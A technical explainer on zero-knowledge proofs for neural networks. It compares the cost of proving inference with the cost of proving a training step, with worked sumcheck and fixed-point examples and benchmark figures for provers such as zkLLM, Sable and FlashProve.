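# The cost of proving neural network training compared with proving inference

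## How a proof of inference works and what it costs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A neural network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. A company that wants to keep its model's weights secret can still run the model on a customer's text and return the answer with a proof that this specific model produced it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

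In inference, a finished neural network takes an input, passes it through its layers once, and produces an output. This is called a forward pass. Training produces the model by alternating forward passes with changes to the weights over a very large number of steps. A proof of inference shows that a committed model gave a stated output on an input. A proof of training shows that a committed model resulted from a declared training procedure on committed data. Inference is simpler to prove, and progress on it has been greater, from an image classifier with 15 million weights in 2021 to a language model with 400 billion in 2026. Proofs of training use most of the same techniques.

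Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives a practical motive for proving inference. A client of a hosted language model receives only text, so it cannot tell whether the provider ran the advertised model, stored its weights at lower precision than promised, or cut the answer short. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list other ways to check, including secure hardware, which requires trust in the chip's maker; repeated execution by several providers, which requires one of them to be honest; and fingerprints of the network's internal values, which give only statistical assurance. A cryptographic proof needs none of that trust, but it takes far more computation than these checks.

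### Prover, verifier and commitment

The prover does the computation and makes the proof, and the verifier checks the proof. A proof system should have three properties: completeness, meaning that an honest prover always convinces the verifier; soundness, meaning that a prover with a false statement has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier; and zero knowledge, meaning that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Not every system has all three. Sable, the prover that Solberg released in November 2026 and the source of many of the figures below, has a soundness error of about one in 2<sup>103</sup> but does not hide the weights.

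Before the first query, the prover publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that prevents anyone from changing them later. One common construction uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The prover first expands the weights with an error-correcting code, so that a change to even one weight alters a large share of the encoded data. It then cuts the encoded data into pieces, hashes each piece, and repeatedly hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, forming a Merkle tree. When the verifier later asks about a position, the prover opens the commitment there by showing the piece and the few fingerprints that connect it to the top of the tree. The other common construction computes a weighted sum of points on an elliptic curve, which gives shorter proofs but needs slower arithmetic.

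A proof of inference is nearly worthless unless the provider first commits to a set of weights, because otherwise it shows only that some set of weights produced the answer. The commitment ties every answer to the same weights. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the provider commits to a model and then proves for each response that this model produced it.

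In most of these protocols, the verifier sends random challenges and the prover answers them. To turn this exchange into a file that a provider can attach to a reply, the prover instead derives each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. The prover cannot predict the hash before fixing its messages, so the hash can replace the verifier's random choice.

### Turning weights into integers

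Ordinary networks use floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point and are rounded in nearly every operation. Solberg explains that this prevents an exact proof because the result depends on the graphics processor's program, how many requests it handles together and the order in which it adds numbers. The same inputs can therefore produce slightly different results, and one changed word in a generated text can change every word after it.

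Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the integers from 0 to *p* − 1 for a large prime *p*, with every result reduced modulo *p*. The weights and inputs must therefore be converted to integers first, usually with fixed-point arithmetic. With a scale of 256, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 187 (0.7312 × 256, rounded) and an input of 1.25 becomes 320. Their product, 59,840, has been scaled by 256 twice, so the prover divides it by 256 and rounds to 234. Converted back, 234/256 is 0.9141, compared with a true product of 0.9140. The proof must also cover the division and rounding, which are repeated after every layer of the network.

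Sable uses *p* = 2,130,706,433, a little under 2<sup>31</sup>, because numbers of that size fit in a single machine word. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2<sup>29</sup>, which is still below *p*. If a sum could exceed *p*, it would wrap around to a small number, and a dishonest prover could pass off a wrong result that equals the right one modulo *p*. Sable therefore attaches a bound to every equation to rule out wrapping. Two earlier provers for language models, zkLLM and zkGPT, work in fields of about 256 bits, where any intermediate value fits easily, but each multiplication takes many machine operations.

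Conversion also makes the model less accurate. Solberg compared the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open language model with 32.5 billion weights, with the original in 16-bit floating point. On a standard text, the two models agreed on the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) at 86.3% of positions. The integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's, while an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version's was only 0.7% higher. The integer model scored 81.8% on exam-style questions, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on school mathematics, against 88.6%. More precise numbers inside the attention mechanism, where the model weighs earlier tokens against each other, would close about a third of the perplexity gap, but the values would then exceed the bounds needed for the field arithmetic to be correct.

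The proof covers the integer model, so it applies to the outputs customers receive only if the provider serves them that model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead leaves the provider's ordinary floating-point service unchanged. Its proof for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time.

### Matrix products and sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the result is a sum of terms, and each term is an input from one row multiplied by the corresponding weight from one column. Sumcheck is an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about such a sum to a check at one random point. A sum with four terms is enough to show how it works.

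Let the row be (3, 1, 4, 2) and the column (2, 1, 3, 5). The prover claims that the sum of products is 6 + 1 + 12 + 10 = 29. Both parties think of each list as two halves. For each place in the halves, the prover draws the straight line that has the first-half entry at *X* = 0 and the second-half entry at *X* = 1. The row turns into (3 + *X*, 1 + *X*) and the column into (2 + *X*, 1 + 4*X*). Multiplying place by place and adding gives

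(3 + *X*)(2 + *X*) + (1 + *X*)(1 + 4*X*) = 7 + 10*X* + 5*X*².

The prover sends the three coefficients. The verifier evaluates the polynomial at 0 and at 1, gets 7 and 22, and confirms that they add up to 29. It then picks a random number, say 3, and evaluates the polynomial there, which gives 82. Putting *X* = 3 into the lines shrinks the row to (6, 4) and the column to (5, 13), and the prover must now show that the products of their matching entries add up to 82.

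The second round repeats the procedure on the shorter lists. The lines are 6 − 2*X* and 5 + 8*X*, and their product is 30 + 38*X* − 16*X*². Its values at 0 and 1 are 30 and 52, which add to 82. The verifier picks 2, where the polynomial equals 42. Each list has shrunk to one number, 2 for the row and 21 for the column, and 2 × 21 is 42.

A false claim fails because the prover cannot predict the random numbers. Suppose it claims 30 instead of 29. It needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 30, such as 7 + 11*X* + 5*X*². At the verifier's point 3 this gives 85, while the honest value is 82, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. The two polynomials differ by *X*, so they agree only at 0, and only a challenge of 0 would have let the prover get away with the false claim. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the chance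 of this happening is at most 2/*p* in each round. With a 31-bit prime that is about one in a billion, which is too high for a proof with hundreds of thousands of challenges. Sable therefore draws its sumcheck challenges from a larger field with about 2<sup>124</sup> elements.

The verifier still has to check that the last two numbers, 2 and 21, are right. The number 21 is a fixed combination of the committed weights, and the prover opens the commitment to show it. The number 2 is a combination of this layer's inputs, which are the previous layer's outputs, so the next sumcheck has to prove it. The proof therefore runs backwards through the network, from the answer to the prompt. At the start, the verifier picks a random point, which merges all the entries of a product into a single claim, so it doesn't have to check them one by one.

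With 32,768 terms instead of four, the protocol takes 15 rounds instead of two. The prover passes over the whole list in the first round, half of it in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. Xia and colleagues note that the prover's work on a matrix product grows only in proportion to the size of the matrices. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes more work than that, so matrix products are a comparatively favourable case for a prover.

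General-purpose proof systems lack this shortcut. They break a program into constraints, which are simple equations such as a single multiplication, and the time and memory they need grow with the number of constraints. *NanoZK* (2026) includes a test of one such tool, EZKL, on a processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. EZKL took 19.3 seconds to prove a single network block of width 64 and ran out of memory on anything wider. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a width of 768.

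### Activations, softmax and lookup arguments

Between the matrix products, a neural network applies functions that are neither sums nor products. An activation function is applied to each value, and the simplest kind replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax takes the exponential of each score in a list and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive shares that add up to one. A finite field has no natural notion of "negative" and no exponential, so provers put the permitted pairs of input and output into a public table. A lookup argument then proves that every pair in the computation appears in that table.

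One widely used argument, LogUp, works as follows. A random combination merges each pair into a single number. The prover commits to a count *m<sub>t</sub>* of how often the computation used each table row *t*. The verifier picks a random α, and the prover shows that

Σ 1/(α − *v<sub>i</sub>*) = Σ *m<sub>t</sub>*/(α − *t*),

where the left side runs over all the values *v<sub>i</sub>* that the computation looked up and the right side over the rows of the table. A value that is missing from the table leaves a fraction on the left with no partner on the right, and the two sides then differ for almost every α. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can take over from there.

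In a small field, a prover could cheat undetected by using the same false value *v* exactly *p* times, because that value's contribution, *p*/(α − *v*), would be zero modulo *p*. A large model can require enough lookups to make this possible. Sable makes 108 billion for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, about fifty times its *p*, so it splits them into 103 chunks of fewer than *p* lookups each.

For softmax, a prover typically looks up the exponential of each score, adds the results, and supplies each exponential's share of the total. It proves the division indirectly, by showing that each share times the total equals the exponential, up to a remainder, and uses another lookup to confirm that the remainder is small enough. The rounding steps in fixed-point arithmetic are proved the same way, and they help explain why Sable uses about 26 million lookups per token.

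Each extra bit of input precision doubles the number of rows in a lookup table. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to split a large input into pieces of 5 to 12 bits and look up each piece. A 24-bit input would need a table of nearly 17 million rows, but two 12-bit pieces need only 4,096 rows each. This works well for the exponential function, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials.

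### Why the prover's work is large and the verifier's small

The verifier checks the proof without repeating the computation. In each sumcheck it reads a few coefficients per round, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of terms. It also checks some openings of the commitments. When Solberg increased the sequence length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the record of the computation grew by a factor of 5.4, while the verifier's hashing grew by a factor of 2.2 and its multiplications in the main field by 1.5.

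The prover must account for every intermediate value, including each layer's output, each attention score, each lookup and each rounding. For 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, it commits to 117 billion field elements, of which 34 billion hold the weights and nearly all the rest hold intermediate values. An ordinary server discards these values as soon as the next layer has used them.

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why proving is slower than plain execution. First, AI chips get their speed from 8-bit and 16-bit matrix units, but provers mostly leave these idle and use the slower integer units. Second, the intermediate values outnumber the weights. Third, the commitment has to process every intermediate value, for example by encoding and hashing it. Fourth, data that does not fit in the chip's memory has to be moved back and forth or recomputed. The researchers also measured six provers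 and found that the most time-consuming step varied from case to case. With zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, opening the commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens (36%), but computing the intermediate values had overtaken it at 2,048 tokens (44%).

The weights are the same for every query, so the prover commits to them once, in advance, and reuses the commitment. For zkLLM's largest model, the commitment takes 986 seconds, compared with 803 seconds for a single proof. The benefit of reuse is clearest with FlashProve, the prover that Anthropic and academic collaborators released in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that its commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. That is about 0.15 milliseconds per request. The number of requests is limited because each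 opening uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. Sable's commitment has no such limit, but Sable does not hide the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model completely. Reuse saves less time, or none, in training because the weights change at every step.

### Measured costs from 2021 to 2026

In November 2021 the most advanced practical prover was *zkCNN* (2021), built for convolutional networks, the usual type for images. It took 88.3 seconds to prove the classification of one image by VGG16, a network with 16 layers and 15 million parameters. The best earlier method would have taken an estimated 1,264 times as long, or about 31 hours. zkCNN's proof was 341 kilobytes long and took 59.3 milliseconds to check.

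zkLLM brought the technique to large language models in 2024. Its largest reported case is LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters: one forward pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and gave a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. Its developer was not optimistic about going further. Haochen Sun, in *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, writes that he ended the project mainly because he could not finish the remaining work, such as adapting models to fixed-point arithmetic, alone or with only a few collaborators. He adds that the overhead compared with 16-bit floating point remained a significant challenge, and that overcoming it "would require revolutionary advancements in cryptography." Later provers have reduced the overhead a good deal with smaller fields, hash-based commitments and careful engineering.

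zkGPT, which came a year after zkLLM, proved a single output token of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor. But a reply has hundreds of tokens, and proving each one separately would mean processing the growing text again every time. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) instead proves the finished reply as a whole. One pass over the prompt and reply gives the model's prediction at every position, and the proof only has to show that each token in the reply follows from the prediction before it. DeepProve reaches about 174 tokens per minute on GPT-2 and 86 on Gemma 3 (270 million parameters), and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spread over several machines, the prover reaches 1,855 tokens per minute.

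The newest systems handle much larger models. FlashProve can prove Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 16 billion per token. Sable proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and renting the processor for that time costs 6.4 cents. Xia and colleagues also cite a vendor, Attestable, that reports a similar speed of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100.

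| System | Model | Hardware | Input | Proving time | Per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | one A100 | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | 0.39 s | Solberg |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | about 32 tokens (inferred) | 21.8 s | 0.68 s | Xia and colleagues |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | whole replies | 174 tokens/min | 0.34 s | Gailly and colleagues |
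| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | whole replies | 86 tokens/min | 0.70 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| FlashProve (Nov 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion active | one H100 | 24 × 1,024 tokens | 223 s | 0.009 s | Solberg |
| Sable (Nov 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 0.023 s | Solberg |
| Sable (Nov 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 0.024 s | Solberg |

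The times per token are hard to compare directly because the models differ in size by a factor of more than 200, and DeepProve and zkGPT ran on ordinary processors. Solberg also divides by model size and gets 30.2 picoseconds per parameter per token for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve (counting active parameters only) and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on this model. By this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, though part of the difference comes from a newer chip and part, presumably, from giving up zero knowledge.

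What counts as a token also varies. FlashProve's throughput of about 110 tokens per second covers all the tokens the prover processes, most of which are in the prompt. Under its default setting, each proof certifies one new token, so a batch of 24 requests yields 24 certified tokens in 223 seconds, or about one every nine seconds. A single request takes longer per token. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a checking method that needs less computation, cites 58.8 seconds for one new token after a 1,024-token prompt.

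### Proving overhead and two ratios that resemble it

Proving overhead is the prover's work divided by the work of running the same computation without a proof. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 53 trillion operations to process 2,048 tokens. An A100 running at half its peak speed would finish those in about a third of a second. zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove the same pass, so a rough estimate of its overhead is more than 2,000.

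By late 2026 the overhead had fallen below 100. Pogorelec reports about 72 for FlashProve across test runs and 94 under the heaviest load. Solberg reports 41 to 50 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B against his own integer serving engine, and about 90 against SGLang, a widely used serving program that runs the model in 8-bit floating point. The choice of baseline can affect the overhead more than the choice of prover. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Solberg reports an overhead of 17 at 4,096 tokens, mainly because his engine generates text with that model very slowly. The same proof has an overhead of 41 when measured against reading the prompt alone.

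The time needed to prove a training step can be meaningfully compared with the time needed to prove a forward pass only if the model, prover, hardware and input are the same. Published figures from different systems don't meet this condition. Xia and colleagues timed VeriLoRA, a prover for a light form of fine-tuning, at 327 seconds for one step of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, while zkLLM took 803 seconds for a forward pass of a model of the same size. These figures don't show that training is faster to prove than inference, because they come from different programs running on different graphics cards. A longer proving time also doesn't imply a higher proving overhead, which is the proving time relative to the running time. If a training step takes three times as long as a forward pass both to run and to prove, the overhead is the same for both.

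The ratio of proving time to verification time has fallen. In zkCNN, proving took about 1,500 times as long as verification. The ratio is about three for a single FlashProve request and about five for Sable, where proving takes 92.5 seconds on a GPU and verification takes 18.8 seconds on one CPU core. Faster provers account for some of this drop. Proofs have also become longer, from 341 kilobytes in zkCNN to 18.8 megabytes in FlashProve and 135 megabytes in Sable. The compiled part of Sable's verifier accounts for only 1.3 of the 18.8 seconds, and Solberg expects a fully compiled verifier to need a few seconds.

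Even so, Solberg's serving engine computes the same 4,096 tokens from scratch in 1.86 seconds on the graphics processor. Someone with that processor and the weights could check the answer faster by rerunning the model. The proof is for someone who has neither, or who isn't allowed to see the weights. To keep the weights hidden, Sable would still need the zero-knowledge layer that Solberg has planned but not built.

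## What a training step adds to the proof

Training repeats one step thousands or millions of times. In each step, the trainer runs a batch of examples through the network, works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight, and changes the weights accordingly. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, write the step as

θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Opt(θ<sub>*t*</sub>, ∇*L*(θ<sub>*t*</sub>), η<sub>*t*</sub>, *s<sub>t</sub>*).

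Here θ stands for all the weights and *L* for the loss, a number measuring how wrong the predictions are. The gradient ∇*L* lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The learning rate η sets the size of the weight changes, and *s* is the optimizer state, the quantities carried from one step to the next. A proof of inference covers only the forward pass, which is the first part of computing ∇*L*, while a proof of training must also cover the rest of that computation and the function Opt.

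### Two more matrix products per layer

A layer multiplies a table of inputs *X*, with one row per token, by its weights *W* to give *Y* = *XW*. The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input. When it reaches this layer, it already has d*Y*, the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of *Y*. It then computes

d*X* = d*Y* · *W*<sup>T</sup>  and  d*W* = *X*<sup>T</sup> · d*Y*,

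where the superscript T swaps a table's rows and columns. The previous layer needs d*X* to continue the backward pass, and the optimizer needs d*W* to change the weights.

For a single token with *X* = (2, 3) and a *W* with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2), *Y* = (17, 14). If d*Y* = (1, −2), the two products give d*X* = (−7, 1) and a d*W* with rows (2, −4) and (3, −6). The −4 in d*W* is easy to check by hand. Raising the weight 4 by a small ε raises the second output by 2ε, because that weight multiplies the input 2. The loss then changes by −2 × 2ε = −4ε.

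In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Each of the two backward products needs the same number again, so the total rises from about 2 to about 6 operations per weight per token. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives the total this way. The products inside attention multiply activations by each other rather than by weights, but each still has two inputs and therefore two backward products. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, accordingly triples the operation count for attention too.

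The factor of three varies with the layer and the batch size. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the ratio of backward to forward operations at 2:1 for most layers and 1:1 for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to pass d*X* to. With very small batches, the ratio rises to 3:1 because the weight update then takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

The prover's sumcheck work also roughly triples, because it depends on the sizes of the matrices, and each of the three products relates one table the size of *X*, one the size of *W* and one the size of *Y*. If a proof consisted only of matrix products, proving time and running time would both triple, so the proving overhead would not change. If training has a higher proving overhead than inference, the difference must therefore come from other parts of the step.

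### Activations, softmax and normalisation in reverse

The backward pass applies the derivative of each function in the forward pass. The simplest activation is ReLU, *A* = max(0, *Z*). Its gradient d*Z* equals the incoming gradient d*A* where *Z* is positive and 0 elsewhere. The prover has already established the sign of each *Z* in the forward pass. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a prover for training small networks, uses the same committed sign bit in both passes.

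Many current language models use a gated activation, SwiGLU. The layer computes two products, *G* and *U*, and combines them entry by entry:

*A* = φ(*G*) ⊙ *U*, with φ(*g*) = *g* σ(*g*) and σ(*g*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*g*</sup>).

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication of matching entries. The gradients are

d*U* = d*A* ⊙ φ(*G*)  and  d*G* = d*A* ⊙ *U* ⊙ φ′(*G*), with φ′(*g*) = σ(*g*) + *g* σ(*g*)(1 − σ(*g*)).

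The derivative φ′ needs its own lookup table. *VeriLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues, proves φ and φ′ by the same procedure, changing only the table. It notes that the backward pass contains more of these non-arithmetic functions than the forward pass.

Softmax turns scores *x<sub>i</sub>* into shares *p<sub>i</sub>*. Its derivative is

d*x<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>* (d*p<sub>i</sub>* − Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *p<sub>j</sub>* d*p<sub>j</sub>*).

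This formula contains no exponential. The prover reuses the shares from the forward pass and has only products, a sum and some rounding left to prove. In attention, the sum runs over all the earlier tokens, and there may be tens of thousands of them. How To Scale Your Model shows that this sum equals a much shorter one, which multiplies each entry of the attention output by its gradient and adds the results. The two sums can round differently in fixed-point arithmetic, so the declared training procedure has to specify which one the trainer uses.

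Normalisation keeps the values in a layer at a steady size. The common version for language models, RMSNorm, divides each token's *d* values by *r*, the square root of their mean square (plus a tiny constant), and multiplies each result by a trained factor γ<sub>*i*</sub>. With *x̂<sub>i</sub>* = *x<sub>i</sub>*/*r* and *h<sub>i</sub>* = γ<sub>*i*</sub> d*y<sub>i</sub>*, the gradient is

d*x<sub>i</sub>* = (1/*r*) (*h<sub>i</sub>* − *x̂<sub>i</sub>* · (1/*d*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>* *x̂<sub>j</sub>*).

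The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the *h* values inside the bracket. The gradient of γ<sub>*i*</sub> is the sum of d*y<sub>i</sub>* *x̂<sub>i</sub>* over all tokens. Again, the inverse square root 1/*r*, which takes the most work, is already available from the forward pass.

Softmax and normalisation account for a larger share of the work in a proof than in ordinary training, where How To Scale Your Model correctly treats them as negligible next to the matrix products. Every rounded value in a proof requires lookups, and the backward pass adds a rounded gradient for nearly every rounded value in the forward pass.

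### The loss and the Adam update

A language model's final scores *z* pass through a softmax to give a probability *p<sub>j</sub>* for each possible next token. The loss for one position is −log *p<sub>c</sub>*, where *c* is the token that actually came next. The gradient takes a simple form:

d*z<sub>j</sub>* = *p<sub>j</sub>* − *y<sub>j</sub>*, with *y<sub>j</sub>* = 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others.

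If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Computing this gradient from the probabilities doesn't require a logarithm, so a proof of training needs one only if the trainer also wants to certify the value of the loss. Sun and colleagues avoid the final softmax as well by testing their prover on a squared-error loss, whose gradient is the prediction minus the target.

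With the gradient in hand, the simplest optimizer, gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of it from the weights: *W* becomes *W* − η d*W*. Large language models usually train with Adam or its close relative AdamW, which keep two running averages for every weight. For a weight *w* with gradient *g* at step *t*, Adam computes

*m<sub>t</sub>* = β<sub>1</sub> *m*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>1</sub>) *g*

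*v<sub>t</sub>* = β<sub>2</sub> *v*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + (1 − β<sub>2</sub>) *g*²

*m̂* = *m<sub>t</sub>* / (1 − β<sub>1</sub><sup>*t*</sup>),  *v̂* = *v<sub>t</sub>* / (1 − β<sub>2</sub><sup>*t*</sup>)

*w<sub>t</sub>* = *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − η *m̂* / (√*v̂* + ε).

The constants β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> are slightly below 1, with defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. The third line corrects for both averages starting at zero, and ε prevents division by zero. AdamW also subtracts a small multiple of *w*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

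To prove the square root, the prover can supply a whole number *r* and show that *r*² ≤ *v̂* < (*r* + 1)², using lookups to check both inequalities. To prove the division, it supplies the quotient and remainder, as it does for softmax.

The optimizer performs perhaps fifteen operations per weight, however many tokens the batch contains. With a batch of a million tokens, the matrix products need six million operations per weight, so an ordinary trainer can ignore the optimizer's arithmetic, but a prover working with smaller batches has to account for it. Even an economical design rounds four times per weight, once for each of the two averages, once for the root and once for the quotient. For a layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, that makes 4.2 million roundings, while the layer's output for 64 tokens needs 65,536. The output would need as many roundings as the optimizer at 4,096 tokens.

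Measured costs of proving training often leave out the optimizer's square roots and averages. Both *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) and the work of Liao and colleagues prove training with plain gradient descent, which uses neither.

### Committing to the weights again and again

In training, a commitment to the weights is out of date after one step, so the prover can't reuse it in millions of later proofs. At zkLLM's speeds for a model with 13 billion parameters, committing to the new weights (986 seconds) would take longer than proving the forward pass (803 seconds). Adam's two averages are each as large as the weights, so committing to them as well would bring the total commitment time to about 49 minutes per step.

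The averages need a commitment because the next step depends on them. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a checking method that has to link steps in the same way as a zero-knowledge proof, though it is not one. It treats a step as a function that takes weights, optimizer state and a batch of data and returns new weights and a new state. The trainer records fingerprints of the weights and state before and after each step, and the fingerprints after one step must match those before the next. If the trainer committed only to the weights, it could replace *m* between two steps with numbers of its choice and push any weight in any direction at the next update, and checking each step separately would not reveal the change.

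Some commitments based on elliptic curves avoid some of this work. With the kind that Sun and colleagues use, multiplying the commitments to two tables gives a commitment to the sum of the tables. A verifier with commitments to the old weights and to the rounded update could compute the commitment to the new weights without the prover's help. The prover would still have to commit to the update and to both averages, though committing to the update takes less computation because its entries are small. Merkle trees, which many of the fast recent provers use, lack this property.

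### Keeping intermediate values for the backward pass

Unlike an inference server, a trainer needs *X* again later, to compute d*W*. How To Scale Your Model calculates that keeping every intermediate value would take about 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. Trainers therefore keep only a fraction of these values and recompute the rest during the backward pass. Recomputing takes time but produces the same values, so the proof doesn't have to cover it separately.

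A prover can recompute values in the same way, but it also has to show that the *X* in the forward product is the same table as the *X* in the product for d*W*. The sumcheck for each product ends in a claim about *X* at a different random point. There are also two claims about *W*, from the products for *Y* and d*X*, and two about d*Y*, from the products for d*X* and d*W*. For each pair, the prover has to show that both claims hold for the same table, for instance by merging them with another short sumcheck. In inference, there is normally one such claim about a layer's weights and one about its inputs.

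### Why small updates need more precision

The previous section's example stored a weight of 0.7312 at a scale of 256, as the integer 187. Suppose the gradient for this weight is 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.01. The weight should then change by 0.0002, which is 0.05 at a scale of 256 and rounds to zero. If the gradient stays at that size, the weight never changes. At a scale of 65,536, the weight is 47,920 and the change is 13, so training can proceed.

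Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say this is why training needs more precise arithmetic than inference. Farooqi, Ghazi and Anwar encountered the problem in *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Simple Models*, where their small prototype used a scale of one million. Gradients below 0.000001 become zero at that scale, which can stop training.

Adam needs more precision because it squares the gradient. A gradient of 0.0001 has a square of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and with β<sub>2</sub> = 0.999 only a thousandth of that, 10<sup>−11</sup>, is added to the average *v*. Recording that amount takes about 36 binary places after the point. If *v* rounds to zero while *m* does not, the update divides by a number close to zero and the weight changes sharply. A prover can give *v* a finer scale than the other tables, but it must then handle larger integers.

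How the prover rounds matters too. Earlier provers for inference rounded down, which takes one equation: *b* is the rounded-down value of *a*/*c* if

*a* = *bc* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < *c*.

Rounding to the nearest integer takes a slightly different one:

2*a* + *c* = 2*cb* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

If *a* = 59,840 and *c* = 256, the quotient is 233.75. The first equation rounds this down to 233. The second rounds it to the nearest integer, 234, since 2 × 59,840 + 256 = 512 × 234 + 128. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compared the two methods on three small image classifiers and found that accuracy was between 9.6 and 11.3 percentage points lower with rounding down.

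Rounding can also distort softmax. If the exponentials are 0.5 and 1, the correct shares are one third and two thirds. At a scale of 1,000, the prover holds the exponentials as 500 and 1,000, with a sum of 1,500, and the shares should be 333 and 667. Dividing directly gives 0 and 1 after rounding. Scaling the sum back first rounds it to 2, which gives shares of 250 and 500. Multiplying the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing by 1,500 gives the correct shares. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues removed their improved softmax, training failed altogether because intermediate values left the permitted range.

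They also measured the price of precision by proving one step of gradient descent on a single example at several scales:

| Scale | Image classifier (MobileNet v2) | Recommender system |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>11</sup> | – | 3.16 s |
| 2<sup>12</sup> | 47.5 s | 5.54 s |
| 2<sup>13</sup> | 87.8 s | 10.49 s |
| 2<sup>14</sup> | 167.0 s | 23.79 s |
| 2<sup>15</sup> | 328.3 s | – |

Each extra bit roughly doubles the proving time, but checking the proof takes about 10 milliseconds or less in every case. The recommender system matched ordinary 32-bit floating-point training at 2<sup>13</sup>. The image classifiers needed 2<sup>15</sup> to come within 0.7 percentage points of floating-point training on three datasets.

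The doubling occurs because this prover needs a larger lookup table for a finer scale. Provers that split numbers into pieces avoid this doubling. In zkDL, which uses a scale of 2<sup>16</sup>, the prover commits to the individual bits of certain values, so the work grows in proportion to the number of bits. Higher precision also adds work that splitting does not remove. Sable's fast 31-bit field suits 8-bit integers, but zkDL uses signed 32-bit integers, and the product of two can reach 2<sup>62</sup>. A training prover must either work in a much larger field, as zkDL does, or break each number into several field elements, so some of the recent gains in proving inference will probably not carry over to training.

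### A layer of 1,024 by 1,024 weights

A single layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has 1,048,576 weights. Suppose for now that the prover commits to every table. For inference, the prover has already committed to the weights, and the new tables are *X* and *Y*. A training step with Adam adds six more tables.

| Table | Entries, 64 tokens | Entries, 4,096 tokens | New in inference | New in training |
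|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* | 65,536 | 4,194,304 | yes | yes |
| *Y* | 65,536 | 4,194,304 | yes | yes |
| d*X* | 65,536 | 4,194,304 | no | yes |
| d*Y* | 65,536 | 4,194,304 | no | yes |
| d*W* | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | no | yes |
| new *W* | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | no | yes |
| Adam's *m* | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | no | yes |
| Adam's *v* | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | no | yes |
| **Total, inference** | 131,072 | 8,388,608 | | |
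| **Total, training** | 4,456,448 | 20,971,520 | | |

Training requires 34 times as many newly committed entries as inference with 64 tokens, and 2.5 times as many with 4,096. For *B* tokens the ratio is 2 + 2,048/*B*, so it approaches 2 as the batch grows. The arithmetic ratio, by contrast, is three for both batches. Plain gradient descent has no *m* or *v*, which lowers the ratio of committed entries to 18 for 64 tokens and 2.25 for 4,096.

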